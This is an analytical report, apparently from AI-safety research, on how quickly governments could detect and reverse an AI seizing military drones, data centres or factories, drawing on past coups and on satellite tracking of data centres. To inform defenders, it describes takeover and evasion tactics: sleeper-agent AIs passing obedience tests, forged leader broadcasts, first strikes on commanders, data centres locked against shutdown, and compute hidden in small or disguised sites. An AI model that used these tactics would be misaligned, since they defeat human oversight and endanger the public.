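| 26 February | 150,000 Russian troops begin a sudden exercise | It is a readiness check |
| 27 February | Armed men seize the Crimean parliament and raise a Russian flag | They are local self-defence forces |
| 28 February | Masked soldiers take over Simferopol airport | They are not Russian troops |
| 4 March | Unmarked soldiers surround Ukrainian bases | There are no Russian soldiers in Crimea |
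| 18 March | Russia annexes Crimea | Crimea is now part of Russia |

Russia had been holding large snap drills since 2013, so the exercise did not stand out, and it hid the movement of troops towards Crimea. The next day, about 50 special-forces soldiers posing as a militia seized Crimea's parliament. Mannik, in an analysis for the Estonian research centre ICDS, estimates that the attackers installed a friendly government and controlled or closed Crimea's entry points within 24 hours. About a week into the operation, Ukraine had lost effective command of its forces on the peninsula.

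Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) reports that Russia's upper house approved sending troops on 1 March 2014. Three days later, President Putin still denied that any were in Crimea. He officially admitted in 2015 that Russian forces had deployed there in February 2014, according to the Kyiv Independent.

The disguise delayed official attribution, but it did not fool everyone. Johnson's Russia List's *From ‘Not Us’ To ‘Why Hide It?’* describes a woman at the airport on 28 February shouting "Russia, Russia!" at the masked soldiers. On the same day, Ukraine's security council met to discuss how to respond to Russian military activity in Crimea. So Ukraine's leaders had a good idea of who was responsible within about a day, but two other problems held them back. The defence minister thought that only 1,500 to 2,000 of some 15,000 Ukrainian troops in Crimea would fight if ordered to. Mannik also points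 to the threat of a much larger Russian attack along the border. Faster attribution might have helped Ukraine win foreign support but would not have solved either problem.

Crimea's vulnerability was visible years before Russia seized it. Agreements in 2010 extended Russia's lease on its naval base there to 2042. Oleksandr Turchynov, Ukraine's acting president during the seizure, later wrote that the agreements also lifted restrictions on Russian troop movements and created the conditions for occupation, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Could Ukraine have stopped Russia's illegal annexation of Crimea in 2014?* Anyone who read the agreements could have seen that Russia had a secure foothold and a legal way to bring in more troops, but not whether or when it would take advantage of this.

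An AI could be harder to identify than the soldiers in Crimea. The flag on the parliament and the troops' equipment pointed to Russia, which also stood to gain. Seized drones would carry the markings of the army that owned them, and a government attacked by its own drones might suspect a bug or a rival state before it suspected an AI.

### When the weapons simply stop obeying

The soldiers in Crimea had to enter a building, but if AI systems already fly an army's drones and guard its depots, a misaligned AI has nothing left to seize. The takeover begins when a commander gives an order and the AI systems don't carry it out. Nobody has broken in, so there is no dwell time to measure, and the drones' location gives no warning because they are still where the army put them.

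Tests of obedience may give no warning either, since a system with a secret loyalty could pass them and have the same clean record as an obedient one. Forethought notes that researchers have already built "sleeper agents", demonstration AI systems that hide their goals until they can act on them. Auditors might still find traces of tampering in a system's code or training data, but if they don't, the first sign comes after the army has lost control of the weapons.

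Officials can measure their exposure to a seizure even if the AI makes no mistakes, because exposure depends on what the army has bought and how it has arranged command. They can compare the weapons that one AI could turn against them with the forces that would still be under human control. In the example of the five suppliers, they would ask whether those forces could defeat 1,600 drones. They would then know whether they could survive a revolt if they had wrongly trusted the AI, but not when one might happen. The answer would be the same whether the AI was loyal or misaligned.

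Forethought proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Governments could apply the same limit to a single AI model. An army that reached the limit would have to stop buying weapons that run on that model, even if the ones it owned had always followed orders.

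## How long defenders have after weapons are seized

If nobody notices the preparation for a seizure, the only warning time is A, the time from the attack until defenders can no longer reverse it. No AI has seized an army's weapons, so the evidence on A comes from human rebels. That evidence is fairly good on how fast governments react, but much weaker on how fast an AI would move.

### Five seizures

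This table measures time from the rebels' first move. Recognition is the point when the government, or what is left of it, realises it faces a seizure. The effective response is the first step that seems to have turned events against the rebels, and identifying that step is partly a matter of judgement.

| Seizure | Recognition | Effective response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algiers, April 1961 | A few hours | Nearly two days: the president speaks on television | Three days: the rebel generals give up |
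| Soviet Union, August 1991 | 14 hours: the plotters announce their takeover | About 20 hours: Boris Yeltsin defies them in public | 73 hours: the president regains control of nuclear forces |
| Turkey, July 2016 | About one hour | Two and a half hours: the president speaks by video call | About 15 hours: the government declares the coup over |
| Wagner mutiny, June 2023 | A few hours | About a day: a negotiated deal | About a day: the mutineers turn back |
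| Mosul, June 2014 | The same day | Two months: US air strikes begin | Three years: Iraq retakes the city |

*Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects studies of political crises in which governments came close to losing control of nuclear weapons. In one, four generals seized Algiers on the night of 21 April 1961 to stop French Algeria from becoming independent. They could count on about 25,000 of the 480,000 French military personnel in the colony. President Charles de Gaulle learned of the coup within hours and spoke on television on the evening of 23 April. Conscripts heard him on transistor radios, and many refused to follow rebel officers. The generals gave up at about 2 a.m. on 25 April.

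Meanwhile, a French base in the Sahara was preparing a nuclear test. Maurice Challe, one of the rebel generals, asked the officer in charge, General Jean Thiry, to keep his "little bomb" for the rebels instead of exploding it. The government in Paris ordered Thiry to go ahead. Thiry hesitated, then detonated the device at 6:05 a.m. on 25 April, four hours after the coup had collapsed. News of the collapse did not reach the base until 11 that night. The test largely failed, releasing roughly one kiloton instead of the planned six to 18.

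Historians disagree about how close the rebels came to having a bomb. The chapter on Algiers in Sokolski and Tertrais argues that de Gaulle mainly wanted to show he was still in charge, and that the device was never really at risk. Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan, in a later chapter, are more worried because the outcome depended on Thiry's personal choice. Both readings fit the facts, since the rebels made no serious attempt to take the device by force, but Thiry could have given it to them.

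At 4:32 p.m. on 18 August 1991, plotters cut off the telephones at Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday home. Gorbachev had one of three portable consoles for authorising a nuclear launch. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff had the other two, which gained extra powers if the president's stayed out of contact. This rule kept an enemy from preventing retaliation by killing the president, but it also let the plotters, who included the defence minister, gain power over nuclear forces by cutting a telephone line.

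They used it the next morning to put those forces on higher alert. Nikolai Sokov, writing in Sokolski and Tertrais, cites an airman whose base near Khabarovsk loaded nuclear weapons onto its aircraft for the first time he could remember. Another chapter reports that the heads of the three strategic services decided to cut the plotters off from the nuclear command system, but Sokov says the alert order bypassed the service heads. It is unclear whether the plotters could have launched missiles without a warning of an incoming attack.

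Turkey's government reacted much faster. Soldiers closed the Bosphorus bridges at about 10 p.m. on 15 July 2016, and the prime minister announced within about an hour that part of the army was attempting an uprising. At around 12:30 a.m. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan called a television presenter, who held her phone up to the camera while he asked people to go into the streets. Outsiders took longer to see which side was winning. In a post on the website Lawfare at 8:35 p.m. on 15 July, Anderson (2016) described the coup as apparently still under way. If that was Washington time, it was about three hours after Erdoğan's call.

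Wagner, a Russian mercenary company, already had its own tanks and air defences when it mutinied in June 2023. Its head, Yevgeny Prigozhin, announced a march against the defence ministry's leaders on the evening of 23 June, and by morning his men held a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don. President Putin called the mutiny treason on television, but a Wagner column kept advancing towards Moscow and shot down several military aircraft. It turned back on the evening of 24 June, about 200 kilometres from the city, after the president of Belarus brokered a deal.

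The Iraqi army's units in Mosul collapsed on 10 June 2014, and Islamic State fighters captured the city and most of the equipment in it. Iraq's next prime minister, Haider al-Abadi, put the loss at 2,300 Humvees. The government understood what had happened the same day and asked parliament for emergency powers, but it had few forces ready to retake the city, so faster recognition would have made little difference, as in Crimea earlier that year.

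### Why some coups collapse so quickly

For *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh examined 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and spent 300 hours interviewing participants. Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which everyone's best choice depends on what the others do. Soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and ending up on the losing side, so plotters tend to win if they can make their victory look inevitable. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that people on the ground find it hard to judge whether a coup will succeed, and that guessing wrong is extremely dangerous.

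This would explain why a speech could do so much to stop a coup. De Gaulle, Yeltsin and Erdoğan spoke before they had beaten the plotters. Their speeches showed undecided soldiers that the plotters had not won, and most of those soldiers then stayed out or helped the government. Putin's speech had no such effect on Wagner's column, perhaps because Wagner's men had already chosen their side.

The table makes defenders look better than they are, because all three coups in it failed. About half of all coups succeed, according to Singh. In a failed coup, the defenders responded in less time than A, so their response time is only a lower bound on A. In Algiers, the French government had at least two days, but the case doesn't show whether it could have waited a week. When a coup succeeds, the defenders either respond too late or never respond effectively. The average response time in the table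 is therefore not a reliable estimate of A, because it includes only responses that were fast enough.

### What delays the use of captured weapons

Seized weapons are not always ready to use. Islamic State could drive Humvees on the day it captured them, and ordinary mechanics could keep them running, which helps explain why the group was still using them years later. It got little use from the American-made tanks it captured, which needed trained crews and specialised parts. Cheap drones are probably more like Humvees than tanks, especially if they fly themselves.

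The rebel pilots in Turkey already knew how to fly their F-16s, but a fighter uses up its fuel in a few hours, so they relied on tanker aircraft from Incirlik air base to stay in the air. The authorities later cut off Incirlik's electricity, and loyal jets bombed the runway at the rebels' main base. Wagner had a similar problem with ammunition. Prigozhin had complained for months that the defence ministry was not sending enough shells, and Wagner could not expect more from the ministry while fighting a long war against it.

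An AI would also need supplies. If it seized 1,600 drones carrying two missiles each, it would have 3,200 shots before it had to reload. Human loaders could refuse or leave, but with robot loaders the AI could continue until the depot was empty, and then it would need a factory or another depot. Loyal troops may therefore achieve more by blowing up the nearest depot on the first day than by chasing the drones.

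Delays are longest for complex weapons designed for another purpose. An automatic mechanism in the test tower was supposed to assemble the French test device, which an aircraft could not drop. The rebels would have needed to design a replacement for the mechanism and find a way to transport the assembled device. Ukraine inherited complete Soviet missiles in 1991 but not the codes to arm them. Sokov writes in Sokolski and Tertrais that Russian experts thought Ukraine could take operational control in nine months. Even then, the missiles would have been a poor deterrent against Russia, because their minimum range was too long to hit Moscow or anything else nearer than the Urals.

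These nine months would have left time for diplomacy, and Ukraine eventually gave up the weapons. But the estimate was for human engineers working in public institutions. An AI might do the design work much faster, although it would still have to get equipment to the missiles and have people or machines install it.

### Locks that buy time

Permissive action links are coded locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right number. In 1960 a team from the US Congress visited European bases where American nuclear weapons were ready for use. At one base it found armed aircraft with foreign pilots, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, President Kennedy halted further shipments of nuclear weapons to European allies until plans for locks were under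 way.

The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) ordered the locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. An attached memo from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, lists four things a lock might be for, from easiest to hardest:

1. stopping one deranged person;
2. meeting the legal requirements for American control;
3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops during a crisis or battle;
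4. making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it by force.

Wiesner wrote that the available equipment could not fully achieve the last aim. Someone who keeps a locked weapon long enough may get it to work or take out the nuclear material. Pauly and Sagan likewise write in Sokolski and Tertrais that even the best modern locks "only delay" use. That delay gives troops time to take the weapon back, provided they know where it is and can reach it. It doesn't help a government that has no troops to send, which was Iraq's problem in Mosul.

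A lock also causes no delay if the attacker has the number. Wiesner noted that the officer guarding the weapon could hold the number if circumstances required, which would return the weapon to its earlier state of readiness. A government is most likely to hand out the numbers during a crisis, when a seizure may also be most likely. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 3150.02* (2014), a manual on nuclear weapon safety, forbids arming a weapon except under war orders or when "directed by competent authority". General Thiry had orders from both Paris and Algiers, so he had to decide which of them had the authority to give those orders.

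Installing locks also takes time. The White House expected to finish the NATO programme in August 1964, more than two years after Kennedy's decision. According to Sokolski and Tertrais, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had old four-digit combination locks in the early 1980s.

Armies could put similar locks on autonomous weapons, so that a drone would need a new code from a person before it could fire. The locks would slow down a misaligned AI only if the AI could not read, guess or issue the codes itself.

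### What changes when the rebel is an AI

Several things that saved past governments would not work against an AI. An AI that controls uncrewed weapons doesn't need soldiers' consent, so a president's speech would not win any of them back. The AI could also forge the speech. In 2016, Turkish viewers believed that the face on the presenter's phone was Erdoğan's, but an AI might broadcast several convincing fakes of him, including one telling loyal troops to surrender. Messages between the AI's machines would take a fraction of a second, whereas the French base in the Sahara waited 21 hours to hear that the coup was over.

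An AI's speed alone could make the historical response times too slow. Turkey's government, the fastest in the table, took two and a half hours to respond effectively. If an AI needed only two hours to secure its position, an equally fast response would come half an hour too late.

An AI that seizes weapons needs machines that people own. If a drone gets its instructions from a model in a distant data centre, cutting the connection makes it much less dangerous, but a drone that carries all the software it needs can keep fighting until it runs out of fuel or ammunition. Military buyers may prefer the second kind because an enemy can't disable it by jamming its signals, though this also makes it harder for its owner to stop.

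Data centres are easier to find than drones, but they may keep running after the power company disconnects them because they have batteries and diesel generators, often with a day or more of fuel. Technicians inside the building could shut everything down in minutes. If the AI had locked them out and put armed robots at the doors, soldiers might have to wait for the diesel to run out or destroy the building. To estimate how long a shutdown would take, a government would need to find out how long each of these steps takes and whether anyone has practised them.

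### A pause at OpenAI

The closest thing to a real test of the switch-off stage is OpenAI's two-week pause in work on its own models, announced in August and described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had decided that Astra, an unreleased model, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its safety policy, which committed it to pausing development at that level. Fortune says it was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

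OpenAI is also expanding an automated system that tracks its models' reasoning, tool use and possible safety violations in real time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Under the company's new safeguards, if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, the suspect process must stop immediately.

The 30 minutes cover recognition and decision. If the halt itself took another minute, the process would stop at most 31 minutes after the alert, even if staff were still arguing.

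Under this rule, doubt stops the process at OpenAI, which helps the defenders. In Algiers, by contrast, doubt about who would win gave Thiry a reason to wait, which could have helped the rebels. But the rule works only if an alert goes off, and a capable AI might avoid triggering one.

OpenAI was also in an unusually good position. It owned the models, could give orders to its own staff, and lost some training time by stopping, whereas an army that grounded its drones for two weeks during a war might lose the war. OpenAI was not trying to recover weapons, and its 30-minute rule would not stop a copy of a model that had escaped to someone else's computers.

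### Stopping an AI that has spread

An AI that has spread to many servers would be much harder to switch off. The news site Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in many data centres at once. A rogue AI would probably copy itself quickly to any server it could reach, so closing every building that officials knew about might not be enough to stop it.

The three last resorts that Vermeer examined for RAND are electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. A nuclear explosion far above the ground produces a pulse that can damage electronics and power lines over a huge area. In 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres would also endanger hospitals, water supplies and the communications that defenders need, and shielded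 computers might still survive it. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosion for the start of a war.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but nobody has the authority or the equipment to do it everywhere. Egypt's government cut off most of the country's access for five days in early 2011. It could do so because a handful of providers carried the traffic, whereas the global internet has tens of thousands of separately run networks. Turning off most of them would disrupt payments, deliveries and emergency services, while copies of the AI could keep running on machines already in place. Drones with their own software would not need the internet.

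Specialised AI tools could do less harm to bystanders, but someone would have to build and test them before the emergency. The tools might lose to a more capable opponent, or spread out of control themselves. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025) describes the study's conclusion as bleak: none of the three methods is reliable, and all face severe practical obstacles and could do catastrophic harm.

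These drawbacks would also slow the response. Officials might close one suspicious data centre after a brief discussion, but they would hesitate to set off nuclear explosions over several continents. They would want to be sure who was attacking, and participants in RAND's exercise on a rogue-AI cyberattack needed that information to shape an international response. If stopping the AI takes half an hour early on but a week of argument later, recognising the threat a few hours late could delay the response by about a week.

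### If the first strike removes the people who would respond

All of this assumes that someone is left to respond. An AI could use the first minutes to kill leaders, cut their communications and destroy the forces still under human control. In that case A would be close to zero, even if the seized weapons ran out of fuel the same evening.

Human plotters have tried this with mixed results. In Turkey, they took the chief of the general staff hostage, bombed parliament and attacked the headquarters of the police special forces. Soldiers went to capture Erdoğan at his holiday hotel, but he had already left. Other police and army units kept fighting, and the mobile phone network stayed up. The Soviet plotters isolated Gorbachev within minutes but left Yeltsin free to lead the resistance. An AI might make fewer mistakes, but it would still have trouble with a government in which many people in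 different places had the authority and means to act, since missing a few of them could be enough to lose.

An AI would also have to avoid harming itself. If it destroyed the power grid, its own data centres would have to run on generators. It would have more reason to attack commanders and the people who operate the off switches, so those people need more protection than their rank might suggest.

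The objection is largely right for nuclear weapons. Gorbachev was cut off from his nuclear forces for 73 hours, and a launch takes minutes. A single use could kill millions of people and most of the government, so defenders need any delay to come before the first use, as it does with a coded lock.

The same approach could help with conventional weapons if their permission to fire expired. Suppose an army's drones need a new code from a human commander every six hours. If an AI killed all the commanders at noon, the last drones would lose their permission by 6 p.m. The AI could do terrible damage in those six hours, but afterward the survivors would face an AI with far fewer working weapons. The drawback is that a foreign enemy could disarm the army by killing its commanders or jamming the codes.

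Nuclear planners have faced this conflict for decades. Peter Feaver, whose work appears in Sokolski and Tertrais, calls it the "always/never" dilemma because weapons must always fire when the proper authority gives the order and never fire otherwise. The Soviet launch system favoured "always", so the president's subordinates gained power if he went silent. A government might accept an expiring code, which favours "never", for drones but reject it for the missiles that deter a nuclear attack. Those missiles would then need other safeguards against an AI that could cut off the president.

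The KGB, the Soviet security service, isolated Gorbachev during the 1991 coup. After the coup, Soviet and then Russian leaders moved the president's bodyguards and communications out of the KGB and into two separate agencies. As far as Sokov could tell, they did not change the launch system.

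## Detecting new factories, data centres and power supplies

An industrial buildup needs land, buildings and electricity, so outsiders should notice it more easily than a flaw in weapons software. The best evidence on spotting large new sites comes from people who track AI data centres. An AI that designed weapons and ran factories would need data centres too, and some of the tracking methods also work on other industrial sites.

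### From bare ground to a running site

The search usually begins with a news story or a tip. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group compiles its public database of AI data centres, describes a case in which press reports placed new Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, but gave no address. Researchers looked through satellite images of the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft data centres they came across while looking for a Meta one in Ohio.

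Once analysts know a site's location, they can follow its construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* divides construction into eight stages: site clearing, planning of the data halls, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling and substations, and commissioning.

At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, land clearing began at the end of May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Anyone who noticed it immediately would have had about 16 months before the first of eight buildings was fully running and about 29 months before the whole site was, since the last two buildings probably started running around 1 November 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range across sites of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt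 of power, about what a million US homes use.

A half-built data centre can look like a warehouse until contractors install a substation, rows of backup generators, and cooling units on the roof or around the walls. A warehouse of the same size has loading bays and trucks along its edges.

The substation may also show how big the owner expects the site to become. In September 2025 only one building was running at Abilene, and an existing 200-megawatt substation could supply the first two. But contractors were already working on another substation with a capacity of one gigawatt. Vantor (2026), a satellite imagery company, says that substations and transmission lines often have to be built at the same time as the data centre.

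It is harder to tell whether a finished building is in use. At Abilene, neatly parked cars suggested that staff had moved in, while trucks and construction equipment suggested that work was continuing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relies partly on coloured smears over the cooling fans in satellite images to tell whether a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia is in use. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each colour. Water vapour above the cooling towers is another sign of use.

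An AI could skip several stages by using an existing building. xAI put its first Memphis cluster in a former appliance factory and had it running in about four months. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* notes that the Stargate site in Lordstown, Ohio, is at a Foxconn plant that already has a substation. An analyst who looked only for cleared land would miss both sites.

### Optical, radar and thermal satellites

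| Type of image | Finest detail | How often | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free optical (Sentinel-2) | 10 metres | About every five days | Finding cleared land and new roofs | Too coarse to count cooling units |
| Commercial optical | About 30 centimetres | Daily or better at a chosen site | Counting fans, generators and vehicles | Cloud, darkness and price |
| Commercial radar | About 25 centimetres | Daily or better at a chosen site | Following construction at night or under cloud | Hard to interpret, and blind to heat |
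| Commercial thermal | 3.5 metres | Limited by the small number of satellites | Checking whether equipment is running | Too coarse to count small units |

The sharpest images are too expensive to buy for every location. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at $15, one set of images of Texas would cost about $10 million. Analysts therefore look for changes in free images and buy sharper ones of the places that interest them, so they are likely to miss a site that changes little on the outside.

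Thermal images can show activity that an ordinary photograph would miss. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart suggest that a working data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day because its chips never stop. An office building, by contrast, cools down when people go home.

Thermal imaging from satellites is promising but fairly new. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), a British company, released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and said it showed "near-real-time activity". But Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the image came from a satellite whose camera had since failed, and that SatVu had no satellite in orbit when it released the image. The company launched a replacement in March 2026. DataCentreNews UK reports that a future fleet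 could pass over a site up to 20 times a day, often enough to catch a plant that ran only at night.

### From cooling towers to computing power

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so the size of a data centre's cooling system roughly indicates how much computing it does. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI calls cooling a "very useful clue" to power consumption. Analysts can then convert power consumption into **H100-equivalents**, a unit of AI computing capacity equal to that of one Nvidia H100 chip.

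Suppose an analyst counts four cooling towers beside a new building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The estimate would go like this:

1. **Cooling capacity.** Epoch AI's model gives a tower of this kind about 30 megawatts, so four can remove 120 megawatts of heat.
2. **Power for the computers.** Some of the heat comes from lights and power supplies. Dividing by an allowance of 1.2 leaves 100 megawatts.
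3. **Number of chips.** If the owner uses Nvidia's GB200 systems, each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment draws about 2.1 kilowatts. The building can hold roughly 48,000 chips.
4. **Computing capacity.** Each of these chips does the work of about 2.5 H100s, giving 120,000 H100-equivalents.

The result is close to the figures for one building at Abilene, which has 103 megawatts of computer power, about 50,000 chips and 127,000 H100-equivalents. Oracle, which owns the chips, confirmed the power figure in September 2026 when it said that six buildings totalled 618 megawatts.

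Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the model's estimate. In the example, that gives a range of 60,000 to 240,000 H100-equivalents. Errors were smaller where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, with the model's estimates between 77% and 118% of that figure. The model did especially well on one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, where it estimated the capacity of seven towers at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

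But an analyst who has only the tower count can overestimate how much power the computers use. Dividing the Omaha figure by 1.2 gives 175 megawatts, more than twice the 79 megawatts of computer power per building that Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists. Some of the towers may be spare, or Google may have allowed for hotter chips later.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and produced a power estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

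The type of chip matters about as much as the cooling. Huawei's Horinger site gets roughly 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Abilene gets about 1,240. If the building in the example contained Huawei chips, its capacity would be nearer 48,000 H100-equivalents than 120,000. Satellites can't show which chips are inside, so analysts infer them from sales records and from what the owner is known to buy, which would be little help if the owner were unknown.

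### Two sites where images contradicted the paperwork

The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images with official accounts of two data centres. In October 2024 the company Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and said it had broken ground. A free satellite image from the previous day supported this, showing a perimeter and disturbed earth. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed bare ground where part of the main building's foundations should have been, and the steel still looked unfinished in August.

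Khazna had promised that the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025. In April it moved completion of the "initial project phase" to December 2026. The images would have helped an analyst predict the delay, although Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures".

An earlier image of Ajman, from May 2024, is more worrying for a warning system. It was taken five months before the announcement and shows two fenced construction yards with some storage units, but nothing that suggests a data centre. Analysts could interpret the early pictures because Khazna later announced what it was building, which a hostile AI would not do.

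The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its site in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, but that aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. Local campaigners had sent up a plane to take the photographs. Thermal photographs published soon afterwards by the Southern Environmental Law Center showed heat coming from 33 of the turbines, so most of the extra ones were in use. After complaints, xAI began removing turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

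The Memphis utility had published the capacity of two of the site's substations. A third was about the same size as one of these, which had a capacity of 150 megawatts, so the study inferred a similar capacity, and the utility's later statements supported this. Epoch AI's cooling method gave a much wider range for the whole site, about 200 to 500 megawatts, which included the published figure of 300.

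Khazna and xAI had both announced their sites. Khazna exaggerated its progress and xAI exceeded its permit, but neither hid the building. The campaigners in Memphis also knew where to send the plane and had a legal limit to compare with the count.

### How small a data centre can escape notice

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate how detection gets harder as a site shrinks. They assume that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts.

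| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling | Buildings it could be confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Few buildings of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings |

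The largest of these sites would need only about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 100 H100-equivalents would fit in a 12-metre container and have the same kind of air conditioning as 43% of American commercial buildings.

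Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts. They base this on a test of Joshua Clymer's classifier, a program that judges whether an image shows a data centre. The classifier found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four misses are a small sample. A classifier that caught half of all small data centres would miss four in a row one time in 16. The largest miss was 3.2 megawatts, so the test also doesn't show at what size between 3.2 and 10 megawatts detection begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

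False alarms could be a bigger problem than missed sites. The United States has about six million commercial buildings. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000, analysts would have about 6,000 false alarms to check. By comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that only 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts.

The Federation of American Scientists is less confident that satellites can find even very large data centres from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic. The classifier's task was easier, because recognising a data centre in a picture of the right building is easier than searching a continent for one. Amazon's standard design is an exception to the 10-megawatt rule. It has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says that one building can house tens of thousands of Amazon's AI chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical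 as chips get hotter.

Epoch AI's coverage gives some idea of how much a determined public search can find. In November 2025 it had located about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By 3 December 2026 the figure was 46%, although the true share could be from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI says its database then covered 99 sites. Most of the remaining capacity is probably not hidden, since Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and had until recently concentrated on the United States. But any hidden site would be in that remainder, and nobody can identify it until the ordinary sites have been listed.

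These limits apply to owners who aren't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out if their owners actively conceal them. An owner could generate power on site or build underground. Vibration sensors might detect an underground plant, but someone has to put them nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching. Tracing chips to their owners could limit how large a hidden cluster might be.

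If concealment raised the detection limit from 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a hidden cluster could double in size 3.3 more times before defenders detected it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A cluster growing at that rate would stay hidden for another 23 months. An AI could also divide 100,000 H100-equivalents among 100 ordinary-looking sites of one megawatt each, but it would then need more buildings and people, and the sites would have to exchange data over longer distances.

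### Factories for robots and weapons

A robot factory doesn't need rows of cooling towers, and there seems to be no published test like Clymer's of how often analysts can recognise such a factory. There is better evidence on recognising some weapons plants.

Plants that handle explosives are the easiest to recognise. Owners space the buildings far apart and surround them with earth banks so that one explosion doesn't set off another. In 2019 researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California used satellite images to identify a probable missile factory that the Saudi government had not announced. They recognised it from its layout and what looked like a stand for testing rocket engines.

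Drone factories can look much more ordinary. Russia makes Iranian-designed attack drones at Alabuga, an industrial park in Tatarstan. In 2023 independent analysts confirmed what some of its halls were for by matching plans in leaked documents to buildings in satellite images. The images alone would have shown only large halls like many others in the park.

Humanoid robots would probably be at least as hard to spot. Car factories park finished cars outside, where analysts can count them, but robots can leave in boxes. If a truck holds 50 boxed robots, a factory making 100,000 a year would send out five or six trucks a day, fewer than many warehouses do. Refitting a car plant would leave even less to see, since the building, road and power lines would already be there.

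An analyst who already suspected a factory could still use repeated images to track extensions, new fences, parked cars and truck traffic. A plant that kept expanding while its car park emptied might be replacing its workers with robots, but it might also have moved the car park, started a night shift or begun bussing people in. The analyst could only guess from these observations how many robots the plant made per month, because output depends on the machines inside and how many hours they run.

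The industries that supply these factories are easier to monitor. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu plans to use thermal images to watch blast furnaces and cement kilns, which stay hot while they are working. A rapid industrial expansion would probably need more of both. But steel from the same furnace can go into bridges, washing machines or robots, so the images would show the growth without showing its purpose.

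Defenders relying on images alone have a fair chance of noticing a large new data centre, power plant or explosives factory, but could easily overlook a robot assembly line in an existing building. Looking for the machines and parts that go into the factory would be a better way to count robots.

### Electricity records and hidden cryptocurrency mines

Electricity records may reveal a data centre that looks ordinary from above. Its demand is high and stays fairly flat overnight, when an office uses much less power. A utility could search its meter records for this pattern. The utility would notice a 10-megawatt customer, but smelters, paper mills and chemical works can have similar demand. A 100-kilowatt customer could be a cold store or a telephone exchange.

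Cryptocurrency mines are a useful test because they also fill buildings with computers that run day and night. Most of their machines can't train or run AI models, but the electrical load is similar. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. By their rule of thumb, that capacity would power about ten million H100-equivalents. The operators of an AI data centre could claim it was one of these mines, and its electricity use would be consistent with that claim.

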